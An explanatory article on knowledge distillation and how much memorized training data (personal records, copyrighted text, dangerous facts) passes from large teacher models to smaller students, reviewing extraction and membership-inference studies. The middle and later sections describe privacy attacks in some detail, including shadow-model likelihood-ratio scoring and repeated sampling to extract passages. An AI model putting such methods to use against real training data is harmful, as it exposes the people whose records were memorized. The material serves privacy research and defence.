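# What small AI models inherit from the large models that train them: memorized information, general skills and how to control the transfer

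## Distillation, memorization and generalization: the terms and the concern

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller. Developers distill because large models are slow and expensive to run, while a student can often keep much of its teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and built on earlier work in which Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed a group of models into one.

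Besides its skills, a teacher model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, also store pieces of the text it learned from, such as names and addresses, pages of books, and instructions for making dangerous things. As distillation becomes routine, it matters more how much of this text reaches the student and whether developers can block it while still passing on the skills.

Distillation is routine. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with newer forms of it. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the pre-training of Google's small open models as similar to that of the previous generation, Gemma 3, which learned by distillation according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). Apple uses another company's model, Google's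 Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) relayed a report that Apple can give Gemini tasks and use its answers and reasoning to make smaller models that run without an internet connection. The deeplearning.ai article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all of Apple's 2026 models as distilled from Gemini, including the two that run on the device. Accounts differ on how much Apple relied on distillation. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* says the cloud models learned from proprietary data first and that Google's data only refined them.

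### How a teacher trains a student

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 262,000 of them in Gemma 4). A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a number that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. Suppose the vocabulary held three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 the logits are halved to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the last token's chance rises from about 1 in 63 to 1 in 11.

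That matters because much of what a teacher has learned is in its small probabilities. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of an image classifier. Given a picture of a BMW, it may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two contains information about which things resemble each other. At temperature 1, both probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. A higher temperature raises them, so they affect training more. The student is trained at the same raised temperature and then used at temperature 1.

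In soft distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. The developer first trains the teacher, then runs it over a body of text (often the teacher's own training text) to get its probabilities for the next token at every position. The student makes its own predictions at the same positions, and training adjusts the student to shrink the gap. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher distribution q and a student distribution p it is

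KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 and the student's are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the divergence is about 0.12 with natural logarithms. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two models, which weights by the student's probabilities instead, gives about 0.16. Researchers call the teacher-weighted version forward KL and the student-weighted version reverse KL. When a small student cannot copy its teacher exactly, the two versions lead to different compromises. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that forward KL emphasizes the alternatives the teacher supports, while reverse KL penalizes the student for favoring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

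In hard distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text, without using the teacher's probabilities. Lambert traces the method to 2016 work by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush, who wanted a student to match its teacher over whole sequences. The exact calculation would require a sum over every sequence the teacher could write, and that number grows exponentially with length, so they used one high-probability output in place of the full set. This approximation is crude but has a large practical advantage, because the student's builder needs only the teacher's answers. The other two forms require the teacher's probabilities and usually a shared vocabulary. Anyone with a paid account can collect answers, and Lambert describes training small open models on the outputs of closed commercial ones as common practice.

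With both methods, the student trains on text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue from its own. An early mistake can lead it into a situation its training didn't cover, where further mistakes become more likely. In a classic analysis of imitation learning, the total penalty for such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, though Lambert cautions that for language models this is an analogy, not a guarantee.

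On-policy distillation addresses this problem by having the student write the text and using the teacher's probabilities to grade each token. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. In the on-policy version, a coach grades each of the novice's own moves. A token's grade is commonly the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token probability 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the grade is about +1.6 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the grade is about −1.6 and training makes the token less likely.

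The form of distillation also determines how memorized text could reach the student. In hard distillation, any memorized passage that the teacher writes out becomes training text for the student. In soft distillation, the student may receive no such text from the teacher, only the unusually high probability the teacher assigns to each next word of the passage. In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and receives the teacher's evaluation of it.

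### Memorization and generalization

Memorization means storing a specific training example, or an arbitrary fact, that can't be worked out from general patterns. For example, a model couldn't work out a person's phone number even if it had studied every other number in the directory. Generalization means handling new cases by using patterns learned from old ones. A model that has learned the rule for addition can give 7,213 for 4,817 + 2,396 even if that sum appears nowhere in its training text.

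Distillation transfers generalization well, as the original experiments showed. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The large network had been trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, and the small network gained much of the benefit even though its own training images were not shifted.

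They then removed every 3 from the student's training set. After one correction to its built-in tendency to answer "3", the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for the other digits, which indicated, for example, that one 2 looked slightly like a 3 and one 8 looked more like it. Leaving something out of a student's data therefore doesn't always keep the student from learning it. It is less clear whether this applies to something like a phone number, which doesn't resemble other data the way a 3 resembles other digits.

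A developer can't realistically aim to pass on a teacher's skills and none of its memorized material, because most of its useful knowledge is memorized. A model can't work out from general understanding that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, what year a treaty took effect, or what the inventors of a programming library named its functions. These facts are arbitrary, and a model has to store them just as it stores the phone number. A student that inherited no memorized material might write grammatical sentences and do sums, but it would know almost nothing about the world. The developer wants the student to learn the capital but not the phone number, and the KL formula doesn't distinguish them, because each is a string of tokens to which the teacher gives high probability.

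### Testing what a student has inherited

One of the two main ways researchers probe for stored data is extraction, which means getting a model to output its training text, usually by giving it the start of a passage. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training example and has it continue by always choosing its most probable next token. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the example counts as memorized. A near-copy with one word changed fails this test, as does a fact restated in other words, so the paper also uses a looser version that accepts approximate matches.

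Membership inference has a narrower goal than extraction. The attacker already has a record and tries to work out from the model's behavior whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can be damaging. If the model was trained on a clinic's files, for example, it can reveal that a named person was a patient there. Membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails, because a model may respond to a training record with unusual confidence even if it can't reproduce it.

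Neither test alone shows that a student got anything from its teacher. A student may complete a passage perfectly because almost any model would, as with a standard software license or a list of the months. It may also have trained on the passage directly, which is common because developers often distill on the same text that trained the teacher. To separate these explanations from inheritance, researchers need a baseline model of the student's size, trained on the original data without a teacher. Borkar and colleagues used a teacher with 12 billion parameters, a student and a baseline with 1.4 billion each, and a million passages of web text for all of them. They count a passage as inherited only if the teacher and the student both memorized it and the baseline did not. The baseline could also recite most of what the student could. Because a model can memorize or miss a passage by chance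 in a single training run, they trained three students and three baselines from different random starts.

Comparisons with models that had no teacher have undermined plausible claims of inheritance before. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether shared teachers explain an arrangement that many small models have in common in how they represent true statements internally, and found the same arrangement in models that never had a teacher. One of these, TinyLlama-1.1B, matched the distilled Llama-3.2-1B to three decimals on the study's main measure.

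The strict definition can miss information that a student got from its teacher. Suppose a student trains only on a hospital chatbot's answers and learns a patient's address, and a baseline trained directly on the hospital's files would have memorized the address too. The strict definition doesn't count the address as inherited, but the patient would, because the address reached a model whose builder never had the files. The definition measures what teaching adds to a student that already sees the data. When the student has no access to the data, the fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same prompts without that teacher's answers.

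### Four kinds of content, and why a small student changes the risk

The concern about inheritance covers four kinds of content, all of which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions. Google's developers filtered the training data to remove unsafe material and certain personal information, and to lower the risk of recitation (repeating source text). They also warn that models trained at this scale can reflect social and cultural biases.

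Personal data and copyrighted text are the easiest to identify because the harm comes from particular strings, such as an address, a chapter or a block of someone's code, so extraction tests suit them well. Dangerous facts, such as the working details of a weapon, are harder to identify because a student model can restate them in new words and do just as much damage. These facts also become more useful when the student has the general skill to apply them, so distinguishing memorization from generalization offers little protection. Unwanted associations and traits are the hardest to identify. A filter that searches for forbidden text can't detect a model's association of a nationality with crime, or its habit of flattering users, because no single passage contains them.

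Larger models generally memorize more, so a small student is safer in that respect, but its size also makes it much harder to supervise. The smallest Gemma 4 model takes up 4.6 gigabytes in its standard form and 0.8 in a compressed one, and Google DeepMind advertises that it runs completely offline on a phone or a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive hobbyist computer. Google released the family under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone copy and modify it. Datawhale's *Gemma 4 Model Introduction* reports more than 400 million downloads of all Gemma models and more than 100,000 variants built by users. A company that finds a leak in a model on its own servers can quickly block the output, but it has no comparable way to fix copies on other people's machines.

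The student's builder may also lack access to the teacher's training data, as when a small firm trains on a commercial model's answers. It then cannot run the standard extraction test, which requires the original passages, or train a baseline on that data. It may not know to check for memorized text.

For years, many privacy researchers took a more hopeful view of this separation. They reasoned that the teacher acts as a privacy barrier if the student learns only from its predictions and never sees the sensitive records. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes several proposed defenses based on this idea, some of which relied on distillation alone. The idea is mathematically sound up to a point. When everything the student knows about the records comes through the teacher, an attack on the student can do no better than the best attack on the teacher.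 But the student could still leak almost as much as the teacher. Distillation alone carries no formal guarantee like that of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the result of training. The argument also fails when the student trains on the sensitive text itself, as students often do.

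## How much of the teacher's training text a student can repeat

Distilled language models usually repeat less of their training text than models of the same size trained without a teacher. A study of translation models found that distilled models repeated more, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how much of the original text the teacher's outputs contain.

### Students that recited less than their baselines

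The main evidence comes from Borkar and colleagues, who took existing Pythia models and trained them further on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The teacher trained on the passages three times, and the student and baseline four times. On the exact 50-token test, the teacher reproduced 0.33% of the passages (about 3,330 in a million), the baseline 0.17% (about 1,700) and the student 0.07% (about 700).

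The student also came last in every other combination of model family and text that they tried:

| Model family | Training text | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | FineWeb (web pages) | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia | Wikitext (Wikipedia articles) | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia | Nemotron-CC-v2 (synthetic text) | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2 | FineWeb | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
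| Qwen-3 | FineWeb | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

On FineWeb, the teachers' memorization rates differ by a factor of 27 and the students' by a factor of less than 4, so a teacher that memorizes heavily doesn't necessarily produce a student that does. The student also repeated less text than the baseline when the test was changed. When near-copies were counted instead of exact ones, the Pythia baseline produced 1,104 and the student 502. When the models were given 100 tokens and had to reproduce the next 100, the baseline's count was 630 and the student's was 316.

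The student predicted unseen text better than the baseline did, so being a worse model doesn't explain why it memorized less. The OLMo-2 student closed almost nine-tenths of the gap in prediction error between baseline and teacher, while the Pythia student closed only about a sixth.

Of the 1,955 passages that the Pythia teacher had memorized and the baseline had not, the student inherited 18, or 0.9%. Borkar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with hard distillation. The teacher received the first 50 tokens of each passage and wrote the rest, and a new student trained on the result. This student's overall rate was also 0.07%, but it inherited 50 of the 1,955 passages, or 2.6%, nearly three times as many as the first student.

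Almost everything else the soft student memorized was easy to memorize. Both the teacher and the baseline had also memorized 676 of its 706 passages. Such passages are repetitive enough to compress well, and models trained from different random starts kept memorizing the same ones. They are regular enough that Borkar and colleagues could predict before distillation which ones the student would memorize. But the three model families had no memorized passages in common, even when they trained on identical data, so a developer who finds the risky passages for a Pythia student can't reuse the list for a Qwen student.

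The inherited share looks larger when measured against what the student memorized. About 27% of the passages the Qwen-3 student memorized had also been memorized by its teacher but not by the baseline, compared with 13% for OLMo-2 and under 3% for Pythia on the same text. Those roughly 700 Qwen-3 passages were fewer than 3% of the at least 26,000 that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not. A person whose address is in the teacher's data would care about this smaller share, while an auditor checking what the student recites would care about the 27%.

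All these students trained on the same passages as their teachers, except the hard student, which trained on at least the first 50 tokens of each. The counts therefore don't show how much text would leak to a student that had never seen it. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) kept the teacher's and students' training data separate and still recovered some of the teacher's text from the students.

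### Why a teacher's probabilities might reduce memorization

Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to what each kind of training rewards. If a passage continues with the word "Tuesday", ordinary training penalizes the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to "Tuesday". The penalty is zero only when p is 1, so every pass over the passage pushes the model toward certainty, even if nothing earlier in the text points to that day. Soft distillation trains the student to match the teacher's distribution instead. If the teacher gives "Tuesday" 0.4 and spreads the rest over the other days, the student's loss is lowest when it does the same, so training doesn't push its probability for "Tuesday" above 0.4.

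To check this, they examined 696 passages that the teacher and baseline had memorized and the student had not. For each passage, they measured the log-probability each model gave to the true text and the model's entropy over the 50 tokens to be recited. Log-probability is high when the model assigns high probability to the correct tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities at each step. It is zero when one token has all the probability and large when the probability is spread across many tokens.

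The teacher had high log-probability and low entropy on these passages, as expected of text it had learned well. The baseline also had high log-probability, but its entropy was much higher. A model can recite a passage despite high entropy because the test always takes the most probable token, so the right token only has to be more probable than each alternative. Borkar and colleagues call this "forced memorization", meaning that ordinary training pushed the small model to give the right tokens high probability even though it couldn't represent the passage well. The student also had high entropy, but its log-probability was low, so it did not recite the text.

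This account fits the measurements but leaves two difficulties. One is that the teacher had memorized these 696 passages, so it predicted their tokens with near certainty and the soft target was almost the same as the text. Distilling at a temperature of 2 softens the target (a 0.99 to 0.01 split between two tokens becomes about 0.91 to 0.09), but a student that matched it perfectly would still recite the passage. The explanation works only if the small student fails to match its teacher and the training loss penalizes that failure less with the soft target than with the text.

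This explanation fits the hard student less well, because that student trained on plain text with the ordinary penalty, as the baseline did, and had no soft targets. Much of its low memorization rate arises because the teacher wrote a different continuation for passages it hadn't memorized, so the student never saw the original. But for the 1,372 passages that both the teacher and the baseline had memorized, the teacher wrote out the true continuation and the student trained on it. The student still memorized only 673 of them, almost the same number as the soft student. Something other than soft probabilities must have kept it from memorizing the rest. Perhaps training on the teacher's more predictable prose makes odd passages harder for the student to retain, but the entropy analysis covered only the soft student.

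### Translation students that memorized more

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) found that students can also memorize more than their baselines. They trained translation models for five language pairs, such as English to German, using 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each. The teacher and the baseline learned from the original translations, and the student learned from the teacher's translations of the same sentences.

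The first measurement was how often each model reproduced an original translation word for word. For English to German, the teacher did so for 12.75% of sentences, the student for 11.12% and the baseline for 10.65%. Averaged over the five language pairs, the students' rate was 3.4% higher in relative terms than the baselines'.

The second measure, extractive memorization, counts the cases in which a model gives the complete original translation after seeing at most three-quarters of the source sentence. One student received a Polish phrase about the team representing Trinidad and Tobago, with the words for the sport cut off, and still answered "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". The share of exactly reproduced sentences that met this test was 57% higher for students than for baselines. The English-to-German student had about 22,000 such cases and its baseline about 12,000.

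The increase is surprising because the students were trained on only 18.4% of the original translations, the ones the teacher reproduced word for word. The baselines were trained on all the original translations and still memorized fewer.

The students also memorized material that came from the teacher. One source sentence about the Dominican Republic's electrical industry ended with the name of a website, AmarillasLatinas.net. When a student received only the start of the sentence, it translated that part and added the website. The teacher did not add the website when given the same fragment. Such cases made up 59% of the students' extractive memorization, so a search for the original translations alone would have missed most of it.

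In the main experiment, the teacher chose the most probable word at every step. When it instead compared several candidate translations before choosing one, extractive memorization generally fell, and in one of the two language pairs tested it dropped slightly below the baseline. Briefly retraining the teacher on cleaner data also reduced extractive memorization.

### What could explain the disagreement

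Dankers and Raunak used hard distillation, while Borkar and colleagues mainly used soft, which may explain part of the difference between their results. It can't explain all of it, because when Borkar and colleagues did use hard distillation, the student also memorized less than half as much as its baseline.

A smaller study, *From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025), also found that distilled students memorized less than students trained directly on the data. Singh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on 10,000 instructions with answers and distilled it into smaller GPT-2 models. The largest student, with 760 million parameters, reproduced 52% of sampled answers after direct training, 47% after soft distillation and 32% after hard distillation. For the smallest, with 120 million parameters, the rates were 33%, 10% and 13%. A method based on reverse KL gave the lowest rates, 9% and 6%.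 Hard distillation reduced memorization at both sizes, but soft distillation reduced it only slightly in the larger student. The study covers only one dataset and one model family.

The task is a more likely explanation. A sentence has only a few good translations, so a skilled model will often match the one in the training data without having memorized it. The students translated better than the baselines, which could account for much of the 3.4% increase in exact matches. Translation skill explains the 57% figure less well, because in that test the model was given only part of the source sentence, though a better model may also be better at guessing how a sentence ends. Web text can continue in far more ways, so matching 50 tokens in a row by skill alone is much harder.

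The translation teachers also evidently reproduced a much larger share of the originals for their students to learn from than the Pythia teacher did. Dankers and Raunak's translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the originals, while Borkar's Pythia teacher reproduced 0.33% of its passages under the 50-token test. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because sentences and web passages differ in length.

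The student's starting weights could also matter. The translation students started from random weights and learned everything from the teacher's output, while the Pythia students could already write English, so distillation only adjusted them. Borkar and colleagues tested distillation during pre-training, and the student memorized 0.06% of the passages, compared with 0.27% for an ordinary Pythia model of the same size. But that student started from a checkpoint near the end of Pythia's training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a student starts from random weights.

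Chance is unlikely to explain the main results. Dankers and Raunak counted thousands of cases in every language pair, and the confidence intervals around Borkar's student and baseline rates are far apart. The comparison of 18 inherited passages with 50 is less certain because it depends on a few dozen texts.

The task and the share of original text that the teacher writes out seem the most likely reasons the two studies differ, but neither study varied the task or trained the same kind of student from both starting points. In both studies, the teacher's most idiosyncratic memories were the least likely to pass to the student. Dankers and Raunak estimated how much each translation depended on the teacher having trained on that exact pair. Students reproduced fewer of the original translations where this dependence was strongest, and they rarely picked up translations that the teacher had given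 a low probability.

### What exact matching misses and what it wrongly counts

Exact matching can underestimate memorization. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter version with only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The model often wrote a question and answer resembling those in its instruction-training data. The researchers then searched this data for the closest match to each output.

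String matching, which compares spelling, counted almost nothing as memorized. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings showed that string matching had missed, by a conservative estimate, at least nine-tenths of the recoverable training data. In one example, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem with the same question, working and answer, but changed some of the wrong multiple-choice options. The embedding score was 0.986 out of 1, while the spelling score was about 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9.

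One group of researchers concluded that distillation is partly an indirect way of training on the teacher's own training data. If a teacher's answers contain reworked training examples, a student trained on those answers also learns from the examples, whatever its developer intended. To test the value of such text, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 examples extracted from a teacher's output. On most benchmarks it roughly matched a model trained on the original examples, though it did better on grade-school math (78% against 74%) and much worse on following precise instructions (50% against 66%). The argument applies most directly to hard distillation.

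The tenfold correction doesn't apply to every kind of content. It makes sense for math problems, because a reworded problem is as useful for training as the original, but not for phone numbers, because a number with two wrong digits isn't a leak. Barbero and colleagues also didn't compare OLMo 2 with a similar model that had never seen the instruction data, so some close matches may be standard exercises that any capable model would write.

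The Borkar test can also miss memorized text because it gives the model only one attempt, always taking the most probable token. Suppose a student would produce the true continuation once in 100 tries when sampling tokens according to their probabilities. The test would probably miss it, but an attacker who sampled 300 times would have about a 95% chance of getting the passage at least once, although they would still have to recognize it.

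Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) showed in *How much do language models memorize?* that exact matching can also overcount memorization. They trained models on web text with all duplicates removed and compared how often each model completed passages it had seen with how often it completed passages it hadn't. As the training set grew, the two rates became nearly equal. At that point, the models were completing passages because the text was predictable, so a match no longer showed that a model had memorized the passage.

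This could apply to Borkar's easy passages, which are highly compressible. But models from other families didn't complete them, as they should have if the passages were merely predictable. This may be partly because each family splits text into tokens differently, so the 50-token windows don't line up. The student may have memorized some of its 706 passages and guessed others, and the published counts don't separate the two.

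### How much a small student can store

A model's size limits how much it can memorize. Morris and colleagues measured this limit by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. They made the training sets larger until the total amount memorized stopped rising, and found that this maximum grew in proportion to the model's size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

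At that rate, a student with one billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. The Pythia student's error on unseen web pages is about 4.1 bits per token, which measures how much of each token it can't predict from context. A 50-token passage therefore takes around 206 bits, so the one-billion-parameter student has room for about 17 million such passages. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits. If we allow 100 bits for a number and the name it belongs to, the student can hold at most 36 million entries.

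Other measurements are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained on invented biographies, stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). A family of very small models in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter when they had to learn random labels. At that rate, the billion-parameter student could store 100 megabytes, still enough for eight million names and numbers.

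Even the highest estimate is small next to what a large teacher learns from. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, even after 100 passes over them. A student with a billion parameters would have to leave out nearly all of them. But this only limits the total a student can memorize, and any particular record could still be included. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so a name that appears on hundreds of pages is at greater risk than one that appears once.

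Capacity helps explain why the Pythia student reproduced less of the training text than its teacher, which has more than eight times as many parameters, but not why it reproduced less than the baseline, which is the same size as the student. By the same arithmetic, the million passages amount to about 1 billion bits and a 1.4-billion-parameter model can hold about 5 billion, so the new text was not too large to fit. Earlier training had presumably used up much of that space, but equally for the student and the baseline, so the difference between them must come from how they were trained.

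### Image models

Image generators behave similarly in some respects. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (Jiang and Zou, 2026) studies diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Consistency distillation trains a student to reach the finished picture in one or a few steps. The student learns to give the same result from two neighboring points on the teacher's path from noise to picture.

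The researchers first made the teachers memorize by training them on only a few thousand images, then compared the teachers' and students' outputs with the training set. With small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, 18% to 22% of the teachers' outputs were near-copies of training images, compared with 0.4% to 2.8% of the students'. With the more varied ImageNet collection, the rates were 17% to 30% for the teachers and below 3% for the students. The students' images were similar in quality to the teachers'. The reduction in copying was much smaller in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. In one setting, the average similarity to training images fell only from 0.36 to 0.34.

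The students in the main experiments started from pre-trained diffusion models rather than from smaller networks, so limited capacity is an unlikely cause. Jiang and Zou base their explanation on a mathematical analysis of a simplified network. During distillation, nearly all of the training signal in this network goes to features that many images share, rather than to those that distinguish one training image from another. As in Borkar's account, the student's training target pulls it less strongly toward individual examples. It is less clear whether the effect is the same, because Jiang and Zou compared students only with their teachers. Their results can't show whether a student memorizes less than it would have if it had learned directly from the images.

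Distillation was less effective at removing near-copies of images that appeared repeatedly in the training data. Jiang and Zou repeated 100 CIFAR-10 images five times each and left the others as single copies. In the categories with repeated images, 74.5% of the teacher's outputs were near-copies, and distillation lowered this only to 33.5%. In a similar test with ImageNet, the teacher's rate was 7% and the student's was zero. Distillation seems to remove light memorization easily, but the student can still reproduce images that the teacher has memorized thoroughly.

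## How a student can reveal data it was never shown

The students that Borkar and colleagues tested had trained on the same passages as their teachers. Some developers train the student on different data to protect the teacher's. A hospital might train a teacher on patient files, have it answer questions about public text, and release only a student trained on those answers. The student is never trained on the patient files, but an attacker may still be able to use it to work out which files the teacher trained on. In small experiments, students have recovered arbitrary facts that only their teachers had memorized.

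### Inferring a record from answers about other records

Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of labeled photographs. They removed near-duplicates and divided the rest into 30,000 pictures for the teacher and 14,725 for the student. They then tested whether they could tell if the teacher had trained on one particular picture, a red parrot labeled "bird", using only the teacher's answers to ten other pictures. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

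Only two of the ten pictures showed birds. The others showed different things in similar shades of red. A teacher that has trained on the parrot associates red slightly more with birds, so it gives these pictures a slightly higher probability of "bird". The student trains on those probabilities and learns the same association. The attack also worked for a yellow car (78%) and a yellow truck (74%). In those cases, nearly all the informative pictures showed the same kind of vehicle as the target.

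A single model's answers don't show whether its probability of "bird" is unusually high. The attacker therefore trains many imitations, called shadow models, half of them with the parrot and half without. For each half, the attacker records the logit for "bird" and fits a bell curve to the results. The score for the model under attack is

score = p_in(z) / p_out(z)

where z is that model's logit and p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at z. Suppose the logits average 6 in models that trained on the parrot and 4 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A logit of 5.5 is then about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the parrot.

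To attack a student, the attacker repeats the whole process for every shadow model, training a teacher with or without the record and then distilling it. Jagielski and colleagues detected the parrot from other pictures by computing how strongly each picture favored the parrot's inclusion, as a ratio, and multiplying the ratios together. Ten independent ratios of 1.3 to 1 would together favor inclusion by about 14 to 1. The method worked only after they used the logit for the parrot's label instead of each picture's own label and kept only the pictures whose answers depended most on the parrot.

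These attacks require the record itself, similar data for training the shadow models and, for the strongest attack on a student, the student's training set. The attack through other pictures used 4,000 shadow models, though Jagielski and colleagues found that it began to beat guessing with 100, which one graphics processor could train in two hours. Shadow copies of a large language model would take far more computing to train. The researchers present this attack mainly as an explanation of how the information reaches the student, and call it generally impractical.

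The researchers also attacked students directly, using the photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and hospital records. Distillation lowered the attacks' average accuracy, but many records were almost as easy to detect through the student as through the teacher, so the average understates the risk to those records. For one record in 20, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on the photographs, 5 on the shopping records and 4 on the hospital records. Some of these records were already hard to detect through the teacher, so a small drop doesn't always mean a high remaining risk.

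The records most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student. Making the teacher more private, for example with differential privacy, should therefore protect the student too. Removing duplicates also helps. Putting the near-duplicate pictures back made the attack more accurate for teacher pictures with a near-copy in the student's set.

### What the data processing inequality guarantees

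The limit on what a student can leak follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be whether a record was in the teacher's data, Y the teacher and Z the student. If the student depends on the record only through the teacher, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An attacker who has the teacher can distill a student from it and attack that student, so the teacher is always at least as useful to the attacker as the student.

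The inequality limits how much a student can leak, but it doesn't guarantee that the student leaks less than its teacher. If the best attack on a teacher is right 90% of the time, the best attack on its student could be right anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time. The limit also assumes that the attacker has full access to the teacher. When a company keeps its teacher behind a chat interface and publishes the student's parameters, an outsider may learn more from the student than from the teacher.

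The inequality also doesn't rank particular attacks, because it concerns only the best possible ones. Jagielski and colleagues detected records more accurately from the finished student than from the teacher's answers used to train it. The student can't contain more information about a record than those answers do, but training seems to combine scattered clues into a form that's easier to detect.

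### Recovering labels that only the teacher memorized

Membership inference shows only whether a record was in the data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested whether the content of a memorized record can pass to a student that never saw it. Hinton's student could recognize the missing 3s because a 3 resembles other digits. Behrens and Zdeborová used random labels to remove any such resemblance.

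In one experiment, researchers scattered points on a plane and randomly gave each point one of three labels. A small neural network, the teacher, memorized every label. The researchers then trained student networks of the same design on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students trained on the plain labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, roughly chance, while students trained on the probabilities the teacher gave each label got about 50%. With 20 possible labels, students trained on the plain labels got about 6% right, and those trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 66%.

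This is possible because the teacher has to divide the plane into regions that give every point its assigned label. The teacher's probabilities at one point indicate how close the nearest borders are and which labels lie across them. From the probabilities at enough points, a student can approximate all the regions, including those around points it never saw.

The second experiment used modular addition, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37 because 150 is 37 more than 113. The teacher was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind language models. It trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Such a network memorizes its examples long before it learns the rule, so Behrens and Zdeborová could stop training when it answered its training pairs correctly but did badly on others.

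Students distilled from this teacher at a temperature of 10 saw only part of the 3,830 pairs. They did better on the held-out pairs that the teacher had memorized than on pairs that neither model had seen. As the students were shown more of the pairs, their accuracy on the held-out memorized pairs reached 100%, while on the unseen pairs they did only as well as the teacher. They had therefore recovered pairs the teacher had memorized without learning to add. Copying the teacher even seems to have kept them from discovering the rule, although they trained five times as long as the teacher.

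### Solving for the teacher's weights

The mathematics is clearest for a linear teacher, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The answer is "yes" if the total, the logit, is positive and "no" if it is negative. Suppose the teacher has two unknown weights, w₁ and w₂, and the student learns that the input (1, 1) has a logit of 1 and the input (1, 3) has a logit of −1:

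w₁ + w₂ = 1
w₁ + 3w₂ = −1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₂ = −1, so w₁ = 2. The student now has all the teacher's weights and can compute the teacher's answer to any input. If the teacher had also memorized "no" for the input (2, 5), the student would correctly answer "no" without having seen that example, because 2 × 2 − 5 = −1.

Plain labels wouldn't have been enough. They show only that the first total is positive and the second is negative, and the weights 2.8 and −1 also produce totals with those signs. A student that learned those weights would get 0.6 for (2, 5) and answer "yes".

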